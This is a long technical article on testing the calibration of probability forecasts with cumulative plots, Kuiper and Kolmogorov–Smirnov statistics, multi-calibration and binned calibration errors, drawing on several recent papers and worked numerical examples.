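The 5% threshold is about 2.24 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov ratio and 2.50 for the Kuiper ratio. For ratios of 2 or more, the P-value is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the ratio, multiplied by four for Kolmogorov–Smirnov or by eight for Kuiper.

If the plot never crosses zero, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper statistics are equal, but the Kuiper P-value is about twice as large, so the Kuiper test is slightly less sensitive. If the plot reaches 1.5σ both above and below zero, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov P-value is 0.27 and the Kuiper P-value is 0.011. Sadatsafavi and Petkau's heart attack model falls between these cases. Its plot rose to 2.8σ above zero and ended 0.7σ below it, which gives P-values of about 0.01 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov and less than 0.002 for Kuiper.

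For the ten forecasts, σ is 0.129. The Kuiper ratio is 0.18/0.129 = 1.39, with a P-value of about 0.61. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov ratio is 1.35, with a P-value of about 0.35. Neither ratio is evidence of miscalibration.

Ten forecasts are too few for the large-sample formulas, so these P-values only illustrate the arithmetic. Sadatsafavi and Petkau simulated calibrated predictions, with 10,000 runs for each combination of sample size and event rate. They judged the Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula acceptable when the sum of S_j(1 − S_j) was at least about 30. For the ten forecasts, that sum is 1.675. It would reach 30 with 180 forecasts if the scores were evenly spread, but would take more than 600 if every score were 5%.

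In smaller samples, the P-values tended to be too large, so the test rejected calibrated predictions less often than intended. Tygert found the same tendency for both statistics in simulations with 100 to 10,000 forecasts. One reason is that Brownian motion can reach its extremes at any moment, while the plot can reach them only at its n + 1 points.

An analyst can avoid the large-sample formula by simulating calibrated outcomes, as is done for consistency bars. The P-value is then the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one. With ten forecasts, a computer could instead list all 1,024 possible sets of outcomes and add up the probabilities of those whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

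### A test that separates the average from the shape

A forecaster can be wrong on average, or right on average but wrong at particular scores. Sadatsafavi and Petkau propose a "bridge" test that checks for the two faults separately and combines the results.

The first part uses the final height. If the forecasts are calibrated, C_n/σ is approximately a standard normal variable, which gives a P-value p_A. For the second part, draw a straight line from the start of the rescaled plot to its end, and find the plot's greatest vertical distance B from this line:

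B = max |C_k/σ − t_k · C_n/σ|

Subtracting the line turns Brownian motion into a *Brownian bridge*, a random path that starts and ends at zero. The bridge is independent of the final height, so the second P-value gives separate evidence. It is

p_B = 2 · (e^(−2B²) − e^(−8B²) + e^(−18B²) − …)

Fisher's method combines the two P-values, p_A and p_B, into a single P-value q(1 − ln q), where q = p_A · p_B. For the ten forecasts, C_n/σ is 0.77 and B is 0.97, so p_A is 0.44, p_B is 0.31 and the combined P-value is 0.41.

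In simulations with 100 to 1,000 cases, the bridge test detected miscalibration more often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in almost every setting. The exceptions were settings where the predictions were wrong only in their overall level, which left no miscalibration for the second part of the bridge test to detect. Sadatsafavi and Petkau did not include the Kuiper statistic, so their results don't show whether the bridge test would also outperform it.

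### Size and significance

The raw Kuiper statistic measures how much miscalibration there is, and its ratio to σ measures how strong the evidence is. For a miscalibrated forecaster, the raw statistic approaches a fixed value as the sample size n grows, while the ratio grows in proportion to √n. The table compares two forecasters with evenly spread scores and leaves out the noise in the plot.

| True frequency r(s) | Forecasts | Kuiper statistic | Kuiper divided by σ |
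|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 + 0.5s | 100 | 0.0625 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 + 0.5s | 10,000 | 0.0625 | 15 |
| 0.99s | 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.2 |
| 0.99s | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 12 |

The first forecaster's scores are wrong by 0.125 on average, and the second's by only 0.005. Yet the test would often miss the first forecaster's errors with 100 forecasts, and would almost certainly detect the second's with a million. The movement in the table would reach 2.5σ with about 270 forecasts from the first forecaster, or about 42,000 from the second.

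Lane notes that a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, because real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly. For the image classifier that Tygert tested on 1.28 million pictures, the Kuiper statistic was only 0.033 but its ratio to σ was 112. The P-value is more informative when perfect calibration is plausible, as in Sadatsafavi and Petkau's example of a model just recalibrated on a new sample.

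*A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) reports size and significance separately for a classifier that estimates the probability that a newly detected object is near Earth. Its significance statistic is the actual number of near-Earth objects minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation, which equals C_n/σ. This statistic checks only global balance, so it would miss the errors of the forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s.

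The raw Kuiper statistic does not estimate the true calibration error, which is the average size of r(s) − s. Without noise, it can't exceed that average, because it counts errors in only one range of scores. For the forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s, it is half the true error. It can also be small when there are large errors that affect few cases. The heart attack model had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.0042, even though it overestimated risk by an average of 0.086 for the 6% of patients most at risk.

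Noise can dominate the raw statistic in small samples, so it is useful to report the statistic next to 1.6σ, its average for a calibrated forecaster. Tygert's 2021 paper on subpopulations recommends a summary statistic mainly for screening. An analyst with many data sets computes it for each one, then studies the plots of those with large values.

### When the P-value is wrong

The formulas assume independent outcomes. If outcomes come in clusters of five identical values, as in the rain example, σ is too small by a factor of √5. If the cases in each cluster are also neighbours on the plot, a calibrated forecaster's Kuiper ratio would exceed 2.5 about 86% of the time instead of 5%. More data would not help, because σ would still be too small by the same factor. The analyst would need a σ that allows for the clusters, or simulations that reproduce them.

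The formulas also treat the scores as fixed before the outcomes are known. If the analyst fitted the scores to the same outcomes, the fit has removed some of the errors. Ordinary logistic regression makes the average score equal the average outcome, so the plot must return to zero and usually wanders less than Brownian motion. The P-value is then too large, so the test can miss real miscalibration. Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest using only the second part of the bridge test in this case, because it already allows for the return to zero. They still consider the tests useful after a small adjustment to the model, such as changing only its intercept.

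Isotonic regression is an extreme case. It gives each group of merged cases a score equal to the group's average outcome. If the analyst tests those scores on the same data and pools the tied cases, the plot is exactly flat, even if the original predictor was poor. A test of recalibrated scores therefore needs new data.

Very unequal weights can also invalidate the formulas. In Tygert's simulation with one heavily weighted case, that case would contribute half of the total variance if the outcomes were equally variable. A single yes-or-no outcome would then cause much of the plot's movement, so the plot would not resemble Brownian motion. Simulating outcomes with the actual weights would still give a valid P-value.

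Scores of exactly 0 or 1 need a separate check. A single event that occurs after receiving a score of 0 disproves perfect calibration, but it moves an unweighted plot by only 1/n.

### The same statistic in machine learning

*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "binning-free" calibration measure for classifiers. It is the largest gap between the running totals of the outcomes and of the scores, each divided by n. The gap after k cases is |C_k|, so the largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

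They show that it equals the true calibration error, apart from noise, when the scores are too high everywhere or too low everywhere. The plot then moves in only one direction and is furthest from zero at the end. They consider this usual for the probability a neural network assigns to its top answer.

When the errors all have the same sign, though, the statistic is just the difference between the average score and the accuracy. One of their image classifiers had an accuracy of 92.4% and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov error of 5.5%. If its scores were too high throughout, their average was about 97.9%, and subtracting the accuracy from that average would have given the same 5.5% without a plot. When the errors change sign, the statistic adds information but is smaller than the true calibration error.

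### Checking many subgroups at once

A predictor can be calibrated for a whole population but not for groups within it. If scores are too high for one group and too low for another, the errors can cancel at every score. A predictor is *multi-calibrated* if it is calibrated within every group on a specified list.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, extend the Kuiper statistic to such lists. Let D_k be the Kuiper statistic for group k and σ_k the standard deviation computed from that group's scores, with k = 0 for the whole population. Their measure is

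M = max (D_k · σ_0/σ_k), over all groups k, including the whole population

Small groups have large Kuiper statistics by chance, so taking the largest D_k would usually pick out a small, noisy group. Dividing by σ_k makes the groups comparable. Multiplying by σ_0 returns the result to the scale of the whole population, so the whole population's term is D_0.

For example, suppose all the groups have evenly spread scores:

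| Group | Cases | Kuiper statistic D_k | D_k/σ_k | D_k · σ_0/σ_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.010 |
| Group A | 400 | 0.08 | 3.9 | 0.016 |
| Group B | 25 | 0.15 | 1.8 | 0.0075 |

Group B has the largest raw statistic, but a calibrated group of 25 could easily produce it. M is 0.016 and comes from Group A, where the evidence of miscalibration is strongest.

Guy and colleagues tested the scaling on predictions of whether Californian households had a tablet computer. They formed up to 1,000 groups by repeatedly splitting the households at random on variables such as county and number of rooms. Recalibrating the predictions with isotonic regression, fitted on separate data, lowered M from 0.057 to 0.017, but the largest unscaled Kuiper statistic rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Chance alone would have produced about 0.2 in the groups with those values, so small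 groups made the unscaled measure too noisy to show the improvement.

In a smaller experiment on Orange County, recalibration reduced the Kuiper statistic for all households to slightly less than its chance average, but M was still 4.5 times σ_0. The usual threshold of 2.5 does not apply to the largest of many ratios, because about 50 of 1,000 calibrated groups would exceed it by chance. Dividing the 5% false alarm rate among 1,000 groups raises the threshold to about 4.4, so the result is only just significant, which suggests that some group remained miscalibrated. The threshold of 4.4 is approximate because the groups could be as small as ten households, too few for the large-sample formula to be reliable.

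M also gives little weight to severe errors in small groups. If the score distributions are similar, the Kuiper statistic for a group of 100 in a population of a million is multiplied by about 0.01. A value of 0.5, which would mean very poor forecasts for that group, would add only 0.005 to the comparison. If the whole population's Kuiper statistic were 0.01, M would not reveal the group's problem. Guy and colleagues therefore consider M most informative once the groups are reasonably well calibrated. An analyst concerned about a particular small group should examine its own Kuiper statistic and P-value.

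## What happened when both plots were tried on the same data

Tygert's 2020 paper and the 2022 paper by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show reliability diagrams and cumulative plots of the same forecasts, including simulated forecasts with known miscalibration. Tygert also co-wrote the 2022 paper, and both papers argue for the cumulative plot. Two 2026 studies by other researchers compare binned and cumulative statistics rather than the plots.

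### Three known patterns at three sample sizes

Tygert chose the scores and the true frequencies, drew outcomes at random, and checked how well each plot recovered the known miscalibration. The tests covered three patterns of miscalibration, each with data sets of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 forecasts. Each data set had one cumulative plot and four reliability diagrams. Two diagrams used equal-width bins and two used equal-count bins, with two different numbers of bins for each type. Noise-free versions of the plots showed the ideal result.

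In the simplest pattern, the scores were evenly spaced and the miscalibration changed linearly from the lowest score to the highest. All the plots worked well with 10,000 and 1,000 forecasts, but the reliability diagrams were much harder to use with 100. The cumulative plot for 100 forecasts still gave roughly the right miscalibration for scores below 0.2 and above 0.8, and showed that there was too little data to detect any miscalibration in between. Tygert judged the cumulative plots only mildly more informative across the three sample sizes, or perhaps just easier to interpret.

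With 100 evenly spaced scores, each of those two end ranges holds 20 forecasts. The slope of the cumulative plot across a range equals the gap in a bin that covers it, so a reliability diagram with five equal bins would give the same two estimates with the same noise. The cumulative plot has the advantage that nobody has to choose those bins in advance. A fault of a given size is also easiest to detect at the ends. For calibrated forecasts, the average of 20 outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.07 when the scores run from 0 to 0.2, compared with 0.11 when they run from 0.4 to 0.6.

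In the second pattern, the scores clustered near 0 and the true frequencies were higher than the scores. Tygert calls this forecaster overconfident, although its scores were too low. The miscalibration was largest on either side of a narrow notch at about 0.25, where the scores were calibrated. With 10,000 and 1,000 forecasts, all the plots worked well enough, but Tygert warns that the reliability diagrams could mislead a reader who didn't check how much the diagrams changed with the number of bins. With 100 forecasts, the two kinds of plot gave similar information.

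Tygert found the cumulative plot perhaps the easiest to interpret for this pattern. It showed significant miscalibration for scores from about 0.1 to 0.23 and from 0.27 to 0.6, with about the right slopes. The notch between those ranges contains about 4% of the scores, which is 400 forecasts out of 10,000 but only four out of 100. If forecasts near 0.25 are calibrated, the average of 400 outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.02, while the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.22, so neither plot could reliably reveal the notch at the smallest sample size.

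In the third pattern, the scores clustered near 1 and the miscalibration rose and fell repeatedly. The cumulative plots showed more of these oscillations than the reliability diagrams did, though the diagrams with equal-count bins showed some. Tygert thought the ups and downs in the diagrams would be hard to interpret without knowing the truth. Readers of a cumulative plot have a similar difficulty, because they must decide which changes of slope are real.

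Tygert also drew both plots for calibrated forecasts at all three sizes. They showed only small deviations, consistent with chance.

These experiments used one random data set for each pattern and size, and Tygert judged the plots by eye while knowing the right answer. So they illustrate what the plots can show, but don't measure how often a reader would detect a fault or raise a false alarm. Tygert concluded that choosing between the plots "may be merely a matter of convenience and personal preference."

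### A larger simulation and a stronger claim

Two years later, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues called binned calibration errors "unreliable and largely unusable". Their main simulation had 32,768 forecasts from a miscalibrated predictor, with scores evenly spaced, clustered near 0 or clustered near 1. They computed four versions of the ECE, using absolute or squared gaps and equal-width or equal-count bins. All four varied widely with the number of bins, and the results did not show which number was best.

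For the scores clustered near 1, the slopes of the cumulative plot matched those of its noise-free version reasonably well. The Kuiper statistic was 0.0229, or 10.2σ, compared with an average of 0.0036, or 1.6σ, for a calibrated predictor. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.0124, or 5.5σ. The Kuiper statistic was nearly twice as large because the plot moved almost equally far above and below zero.

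Noise accounts for some of the change in the ECE as the number of bins changes. For 32,768 calibrated forecasts with evenly spread scores, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.007 with 16 bins, 0.014 with 64 and 0.08 with 2,048. An analyst who compares the ECE with these values, or subtracts the noise, is less likely to be confused by the effect of the number of bins.

The paper's noise-floor simulations showed the sharpest contrast. The ECE hardly separated calibrated from miscalibrated data. On the same data, the Kuiper and Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, divided by σ, stayed near the averages expected by chance for the calibrated forecasts and kept rising with the sample size for the miscalibrated ones.

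However, those simulations put only 16 outcomes in each bin, so 32,768 forecasts were split into 2,048 bins. The reliability diagrams in the same paper use 16 or 64 bins for these data. The usual ECE adds up the absolute changes in the cumulative plot's height from one bin boundary to the next, so it can't be smaller than the difference between the plot's greatest and least heights at those boundaries. If two of the boundaries are close to the plot's highest and lowest points, the ECE with 16 equal-count bins is at least about 0.02. That is three times what noise would produce, so it would probably have distinguished the miscalibrated predictor from a calibrated one. The simulations are good evidence against using very narrow bins, but they don't justify abandoning binned errors.

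Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object on more practical grounds that an analyst can change the result by changing the bins, on purpose or by accident. They consider this especially troublesome when regulators want one standard for everyone. If a regulator fixed the number of bins in advance, small data sets would have too few outcomes per bin and large ones would lose detail. The Kuiper statistic doesn't use bins.

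### A thousand classes of photographs

In the same paper, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues then ran a ready-made image classifier, ResNet18, on all 1,281,167 labelled photographs in ImageNet, which are divided into 1,000 classes. As in Tygert's image example, the event was that the classifier's top answer was right.

The classifier was trained on these same photographs, so the results don't show how well calibrated it would be on new ones. The scores also depended on the outcomes, which breaks an assumption behind the P-values. The comparison of the two plots is still fair, because both use the same scores and outcomes.

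The paper gives detailed results for five single classes, each with about 1,300 photographs, and for the whole collection.

| Photographs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Kuiper statistic | Kuiper divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night snake | 0.081 | 0.083 | 6.8 |
| Sidewinder | 0.071 | 0.108 | 8.3 |
| Eskimo dog | 0.055 | 0.067 | 5.2 |
| Wild boar | 0.116 | 0.117 | 10.2 |
| Sunglasses | 0.100 | 0.100 | 8.0 |
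| All 1,000 classes | 0.033 | 0.033 | 111.7 |

All six Kuiper ratios are far above the usual threshold of 2.5. The whole collection has the smallest Kuiper statistic but, because of its size, gives by far the strongest evidence of miscalibration. For the sidewinder, the cumulative plot goes well above and well below zero, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic leaves out about a third of the movement.

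In each of the five classes, the ECE varied enormously with even modest changes in the number of bins. For the whole collection, it was fairly stable from 8 bins to 1,024, and the researchers accept that it could be a decent measure there. Noise helps explain the difference. A rough calculation for calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 shows that, with 1,300 forecasts, noise alone produces an ECE of about 0.02 with 8 bins and 0.05 with 32. With 1.28 million forecasts, it produces less than 0.001 with 8 bins and less than 0.01 with 1,024.

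Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the photographs, suggesting that binned errors are most meaningful when the calibration function is smooth and the sample is much larger than a significance test would need. This claim is narrower and better supported than their general verdict that such errors are largely unusable.

The reliability diagrams of the whole collection had 128 or 1,024 bins. The researchers say that only the cumulative plot "conveniently" shows that the third of the photographs with scores of at least 0.97 are well calibrated. These photographs would occupy only about four points in a diagram with 128 equal-width bins, and about 43 points, crowded against the right-hand edge, in one with 128 equal-count bins. The diagram itself would not show how many photographs those points represent, though a histogram below it would. An analyst who already suspected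 that the top scores mattered could also redraw the diagram for that range.

"Well calibrated" here means that the errors are small compared with those elsewhere. A score of at least 0.97 can be too low by at most 0.03, so the plot can't climb steeply in that region. If nearly all of the plot's movement of 0.033 comes from the other two-thirds of the photographs, their average miscalibration is about 0.05. An average error of 0.01 in the top third would move the plot by only 0.003, so that part would look almost flat beside the rest, although with this much data that movement would be about 11σ.

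### Recalibration methods that win on ECE and lose on Kuiper

The choice of statistic also affects which recalibration methods look best. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that learn a correction from one set of scores and outcomes and then apply it to a separate test set. For yes-or-no events, it ranks 19 methods and the uncorrected scores by how much each improves several measures, including the ECE with 15 bins, the Kuiper statistic and the Brier score.

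Three benchmarks cover such events. TabRepo-binary pairs eight standard classifiers with 104 data tables, which gives 832 experiments. TabArena-binary has 314 experiments with newer classifiers, and CV-binary has 13 with image classifiers. A different method ranked first by ECE on each benchmark, but all three methods use bins.

| Benchmark | Method ranked first by ECE | Rank by Kuiper | Rank by Brier score |
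|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo-binary | Equal-count binning | 19th of 20 | 20th of 20 |
| TabArena-binary | Logistic correction, then binning | 18th of 20 | 19th of 20 |
| CV-binary | Average over many binnings | 3rd of 20 | 17th of 20 |

Equal-count binning replaces each score with the frequency of the event in that score's bin, measured on the data used for the correction. On TabRepo-binary, it lowered the ECE by 0.024 on average but worsened the Brier score by 0.004 and cut accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The Kuiper statistic rose by 0.003 (95% margin ±0.004), which shows no sign of improvement and no clear evidence of harm.

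Berta and colleagues explain that binned estimates of calibration error favour methods that use bins, and that they do not measure any loss in the ability to tell cases apart. They therefore rank the methods by Brier score, which includes that loss. Their preferred methods make smooth corrections, and the one that ranked first by Brier score on both sets of tables ranked 13th and 7th by ECE, but 5th and 1st by Kuiper.

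The Kuiper statistic measures only calibration, so a forecaster who always gave the base rate would do well on it. The lost information therefore doesn't explain the low Kuiper ranks, even though they agree with the Brier score, which does reflect that loss.

Tied scores may partly explain why ECE and the Kuiper statistic rank methods differently. Binning and isotonic regression both produce ties, and the order of tied cases can change the Kuiper statistic. Centred isotonic regression removes most of the ties by replacing the flat steps of the isotonic curve with sloping lines. On TabRepo-binary, ordinary isotonic regression ranked 5th by ECE and 16th by Kuiper, while the centred version ranked 10th by ECE and 2nd by Kuiper. Such a large change in rank after a small change to the curve suggests that the ties matter. Pooling tied cases before computing the statistic would remove any such effect.

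The results on images don't fit the pattern as well, because the method that ranked first by ECE ranked third by Kuiper. But that benchmark is small, with 13 experiments on three data sets. We also can't tell from any of these real data sets which statistic is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true calibration function. The benchmark still shows that someone who picked a recalibration method by its 15-bin ECE could end up with worse forecasts overall.

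### Binned and cumulative tests for logistic regression

Simulations can measure how often a test gives the right answer. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) compare more than twenty tests in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, using samples of 200 to 5,000 cases and 10,000 simulated data sets for each setting. The tests include the Hosmer–Lemeshow test with ten bins and a cumulative test by Stute and Zhu.

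The Stute–Zhu test sorts the cases by predicted probability and adds up outcome minus prediction, exactly as a cumulative plot does. In the notation used for the plot, its statistic is

T = Σ C_k², summed over k = 1 to n

so it depends on the plot's height at every rank, while the Kuiper statistic uses only the highest and lowest points. For the ten forecasts, T is 0.118. Calibrated forecasts with the same scores would average 0.092, so T again gives no sign of miscalibration.

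To find a P-value, the test simulates new outcomes from the fitted model, refits the model to them, and recomputes T. The study repeated this 200 times for each data set. Unlike the standard P-value formula for the Kuiper statistic, refitting accounts for the errors that the original fit removed.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory first measured false alarms by fitting the correct model to data from five distributions. The Stute–Zhu test's false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% for every distribution and sample size, and it averaged 1.0% when the intended rate was 1%. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test's rate was also close to 5% in the easier settings with at least 500 cases, and the researchers judge that the test controls false alarms adequately.

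They then fitted models that left out a term affecting the true risk. In one setting, the true risk depended on the square of a variable x, but the fitted model included only x. In the severe version, the risk was 40% at x = −3, 5% at x = −1.5 and 95% at x = 3. The model couldn't reproduce this pattern because its predicted risk could only rise or only fall as x increased. In the mild version, the risk at x = −3 was 1%, so the model's curve was almost the right shape. In another setting, the model left out an interaction, so it assumed that x had the same effect in two groups when the effect actually differed.

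The Stute–Zhu test was consistently among the most powerful, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test was less powerful, especially when the fault was mild. The simulations also appear in Ebrahim's 2026 thesis, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms...*, which ranks Stute–Zhu among the three best tests for detecting a missing squared term with a mild effect. The study's first author wrote the thesis and used the same design, so it isn't independent confirmation.

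A cumulative test is well suited to detecting when a model misses a smooth curve, because the model's errors tend to keep the same sign over a long range of scores and so add up. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test squares the gap in each bin separately, so it gives no extra weight to neighbouring gaps with the same sign. But McCullagh's test, which is neither binned nor cumulative, had the best results overall. It divides each squared error by its variance and checks whether the total is larger or smaller than expected. With only 200 cases, it detected the severe missing interaction more than 70% of the time.

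The advantage of cumulative tests may not carry over to other forecasts. Fitting a logistic regression already corrects most errors in the overall level and spread of its probabilities, so the study mainly tested for the subtler errors that remained. With 100 evenly spread forecasts, the Kuiper test would often miss the fault of the too-extreme forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s. But for the same forecasts, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic with ten bins would average about 47, far above its 5% threshold of 18.3.

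About 30 of the 47 comes from the lowest and highest bins. If the scores were right, outcomes there would hardly vary, so even a few unexpected outcomes add a lot to the total. The usual threshold is unreliable because those bins have so few expected events, but the analyst could find a valid one by simulating calibrated outcomes. For this forecaster, the binned test would still be the more sensitive of the two.

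The study also used only ten bins for its binned tests and did not include T-Cal, which adapts the number of bins to the data. The results therefore favour one cumulative test over the conventional version of one binned test.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory fitted a model of low birth weight to real data on 188 births, leaving out two interactions that earlier researchers had found. Neither the Hosmer–Lemeshow test (P = 0.26) nor the Stute–Zhu test (P = 0.12) rejected the model. Both tests sort cases by predicted risk and compare average outcomes with average predictions, so they can miss an omitted interaction. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a model can leave out an interaction and still be calibrated.

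The researchers argue that a reliability diagram showed a problem that the tests did not detect. They drew it with a smooth curve instead of bins, and the curve waved above and below the diagonal, with a dip at predicted risks of 0.4 to 0.5. When they added the two interactions to the model, the curve moved back towards the diagonal, and they take this as confirmation that the wave was real. This is weak evidence because an average over 30 births near a risk of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a curve based on 188 births will deviate from the diagonal by chance. Adding terms fitted to the same births may also straighten the curve whether or not the interactions are real. In Ebrahim's thesis, the two tests that had rejected the original model still rejected the corrected one.

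### Reading slopes and reading gaps

The case for drawing a cumulative plot, rather than just computing a statistic from it, depends partly on how well people can read it. Tygert says that slope is "easy to perceive with quantitative precision", as do Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, but neither paper tests this on readers. An experiment could show people both plots of forecasts with known miscalibration, ask them where the forecasts are wrong and by how much, and check their answers. It would also need calibrated forecasts, to see which plot causes more false alarms.

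Readers may misread either plot. How steep a cumulative plot looks depends on its vertical scale. On a square panel whose vertical axis covers a range of 0.07, a slope of 0.1 makes an angle of 55 degrees with the horizontal. If the axis covers 0.2, the angle is 27 degrees. Readers who compare two plots by eye could therefore think that one forecaster is much worse than another when both are equally miscalibrated. They have to calculate the slopes to avoid this mistake.

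On a reliability diagram with both axes from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.1 always takes up a tenth of the panel's height. But readers have to measure it vertically from the diagonal. The shortest distance from the point to the diagonal is about 0.07, so anyone who judges the gap by that distance will underestimate it by about 30%.

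## What a cumulative plot hides, and what it guarantees for decisions

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues say that cumulative methods impose no "explicit trade-off" between resolution and noise. An implicit trade-off remains, because the slope over a short stretch of the plot is as noisy as the gap in a narrow bin. This trade-off affects how long a stretch a reader needs to judge a slope and which kinds of error the Kuiper statistic can detect.

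### How long a stretch to read

For 5,000 forecasts with scores s spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the average of s(1 − s) is 0.22, so a slope has a standard error of about 0.021 when measured over 500 forecasts and about 0.066 when measured over 50.

The Kuiper statistic is much better at detecting long runs of errors than short ones. For these 5,000 forecasts, σ is 0.0066, so the usual 5% threshold of 2.5σ is 0.0166, or 83 events more or fewer than expected. A run of forecasts that are all wrong by the same amount therefore reaches the threshold by itself only if the error times the number of forecasts in the run is at least 83. A single bin placed in advance around exactly those forecasts needs a gap of only about two standard errors to detect the error.

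| Size of the error | Forecasts needed to reach the Kuiper threshold | Forecasts needed in one well-placed bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 415 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 829 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 1,658 | 352 |
| 0.02 | 4,146 | 2,200 |

Analysts rarely know where to place that one bin. If they use about 80 bins and divide the 5% false alarm rate among them, an error of 0.2 has to fill a bin of about 65 forecasts to be detected, which is still far fewer than 415. The binned method's advantage shrinks as the error becomes smaller and more widespread.

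### Errors that alternate quickly

A forecaster whose errors keep changing sign can be badly miscalibrated without moving the cumulative plot much. Keep the same 5,000 scores, and let t be the share of forecasts with lower scores, so that t runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the miscalibration is

r(s) − s = 0.2 sin(100πt)

The true frequency then swings above and below the score 50 times. Each cycle covers 100 forecasts and 0.012 of the score scale. The average absolute error is 0.2 × 2/π, or 0.127.

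The cumulative plot rises by 0.0013 in the first half of each cycle and falls by the same amount in the second, so its range without noise would be 0.0013. Noise alone produces an average range of about 0.011, so the plot would look like a calibrated forecaster's. The Kuiper test would reject calibration only about 5% of the time, the same rate as if the forecasts were calibrated. By a rough calculation, the test would need about 200,000 forecasts to detect this fault half the time.

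A chi-squared test on 100 equal-count bins easily detects the fault with 5,000 forecasts. Each bin covers half a cycle, so its gap is 0.127, up or down. That is only about 1.9 standard errors, but the test sums the squares of all 100 gaps, each measured in standard errors. The statistic would average about 465, compared with 100 for a calibrated forecaster and a 5% threshold of 124.

This success depends on where the bins start. If the analyst shifts them by half a bin's width, the errors in every full bin cancel, as they did with 100 bins in Kipnis's example, and only the two half-sized bins at the ends show any gap. The statistic would then average about 98, slightly less than the 101 expected under calibration. Ten wide bins would also miss the oscillation, because each would hold five whole cycles. With 200 bins, each cycle would span four bins, and the test would detect the oscillation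 wherever the boundaries fell.

The cumulative plot still contains all these gaps, but a reader can't add up 100 small rises and falls by eye.

Suppose instead that the scores in the lower half are all too low by 0.05 and the rest are right. The average error is 0.025, a fifth of the oscillating forecaster's. But these errors all have the same sign, so the plot climbs steadily to 0.025, which is 3.8σ.

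### Cutoff Calibration Error

Whether it matters that the plot misses fast oscillation depends on how people use the forecasts. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that many decisions depend only on whether a probability passes some threshold. A doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but may need to know whether it exceeds 80%. They therefore propose measuring the total error over ranges of scores:

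Cutoff Calibration Error = max |E[(R − S) · 1(S in I)]|, over all ranges of scores I

Here E is the average over the whole population, and 1(S in I) is 1 for cases with scores in the range I and 0 for the others. This is the population form of the Kuiper statistic. Averaging over a sample instead gives the Kuiper statistic itself, with tied cases pooled. They are pooled because a range of scores includes either all the cases with a given score or none of them. The Cutoff error is 0.0013 for the oscillating forecaster and 0.025 for the one with the steady error.

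Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for any population, the sample value is within (20 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√n whatever the calibration function looks like. The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in most samples. With 5,000 forecasts and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.32, about 30 times the average range that noise produces in the example above.

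They compare the Cutoff error with the true calibration error and with the *distance from calibration*, which Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The distance is the smallest average change to the scores that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. If we replace each of the oscillating forecaster's scores with the average score in its cycle, the errors within each cycle cancel, so the new scores are calibrated. This moves the scores by only 0.003 on average, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.003, even though the average error is 0.127.

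The three measures satisfy

(distance from calibration)² / 9 ≤ Cutoff error ≤ true calibration error

The second inequality is the same limit that applies to the Kuiper statistic without noise. To prove the first, Rossellini and colleagues divide the scores into N equal-width bins and replace each score with the frequency of events in its bin, which makes the new scores calibrated. The average change in score is at most 1/N plus N times the Cutoff error. The first term accounts for the spread of scores within a bin, and the second for the gaps between scores and event frequencies across the N bins. Choosing N close to 1/√(Cutoff error) gives a distance of at most three times the square root of the Cutoff error.

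### What a small Cutoff error guarantees

Rossellini and colleagues consider a decision maker who acts if the score is at least τ. The loss is τ if they act and the event doesn't happen, and 1 − τ if they don't act and it does. If the true probability is r, the expected loss is τ(1 − r) from acting and (1 − τ)r from not acting, so acting is better exactly when r is above τ. The rule is therefore the best possible one if the scores are calibrated.

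If the scores are not calibrated, the decision maker might do better by replacing each score s with another number h(s) before comparing it with the threshold τ. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if h is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls with the score, this replacement can't lower the expected loss by more than twice the Cutoff error.

The proof bounds the saving from the decisions that the relabelling changes. If the relabelling leads to action in some range of scores below τ, the saving is the total of R − τ over that range, averaged over the population. Every score there is below τ, so the saving is no more than the total of R − S, which can't exceed the Cutoff error. The same argument limits the saving from any range above τ where the relabelling prevents action. A monotone relabelling changes decisions in at most one unbroken range on each side of τ, which gives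 the factor of two.

The proof also implies a tighter limit for relabellings that keep the scores in order. Such a relabelling only moves the threshold up or down, so decisions change on only one side of τ, and the saving is at most the Cutoff error. The factor of two is needed for relabellings that reverse the order.

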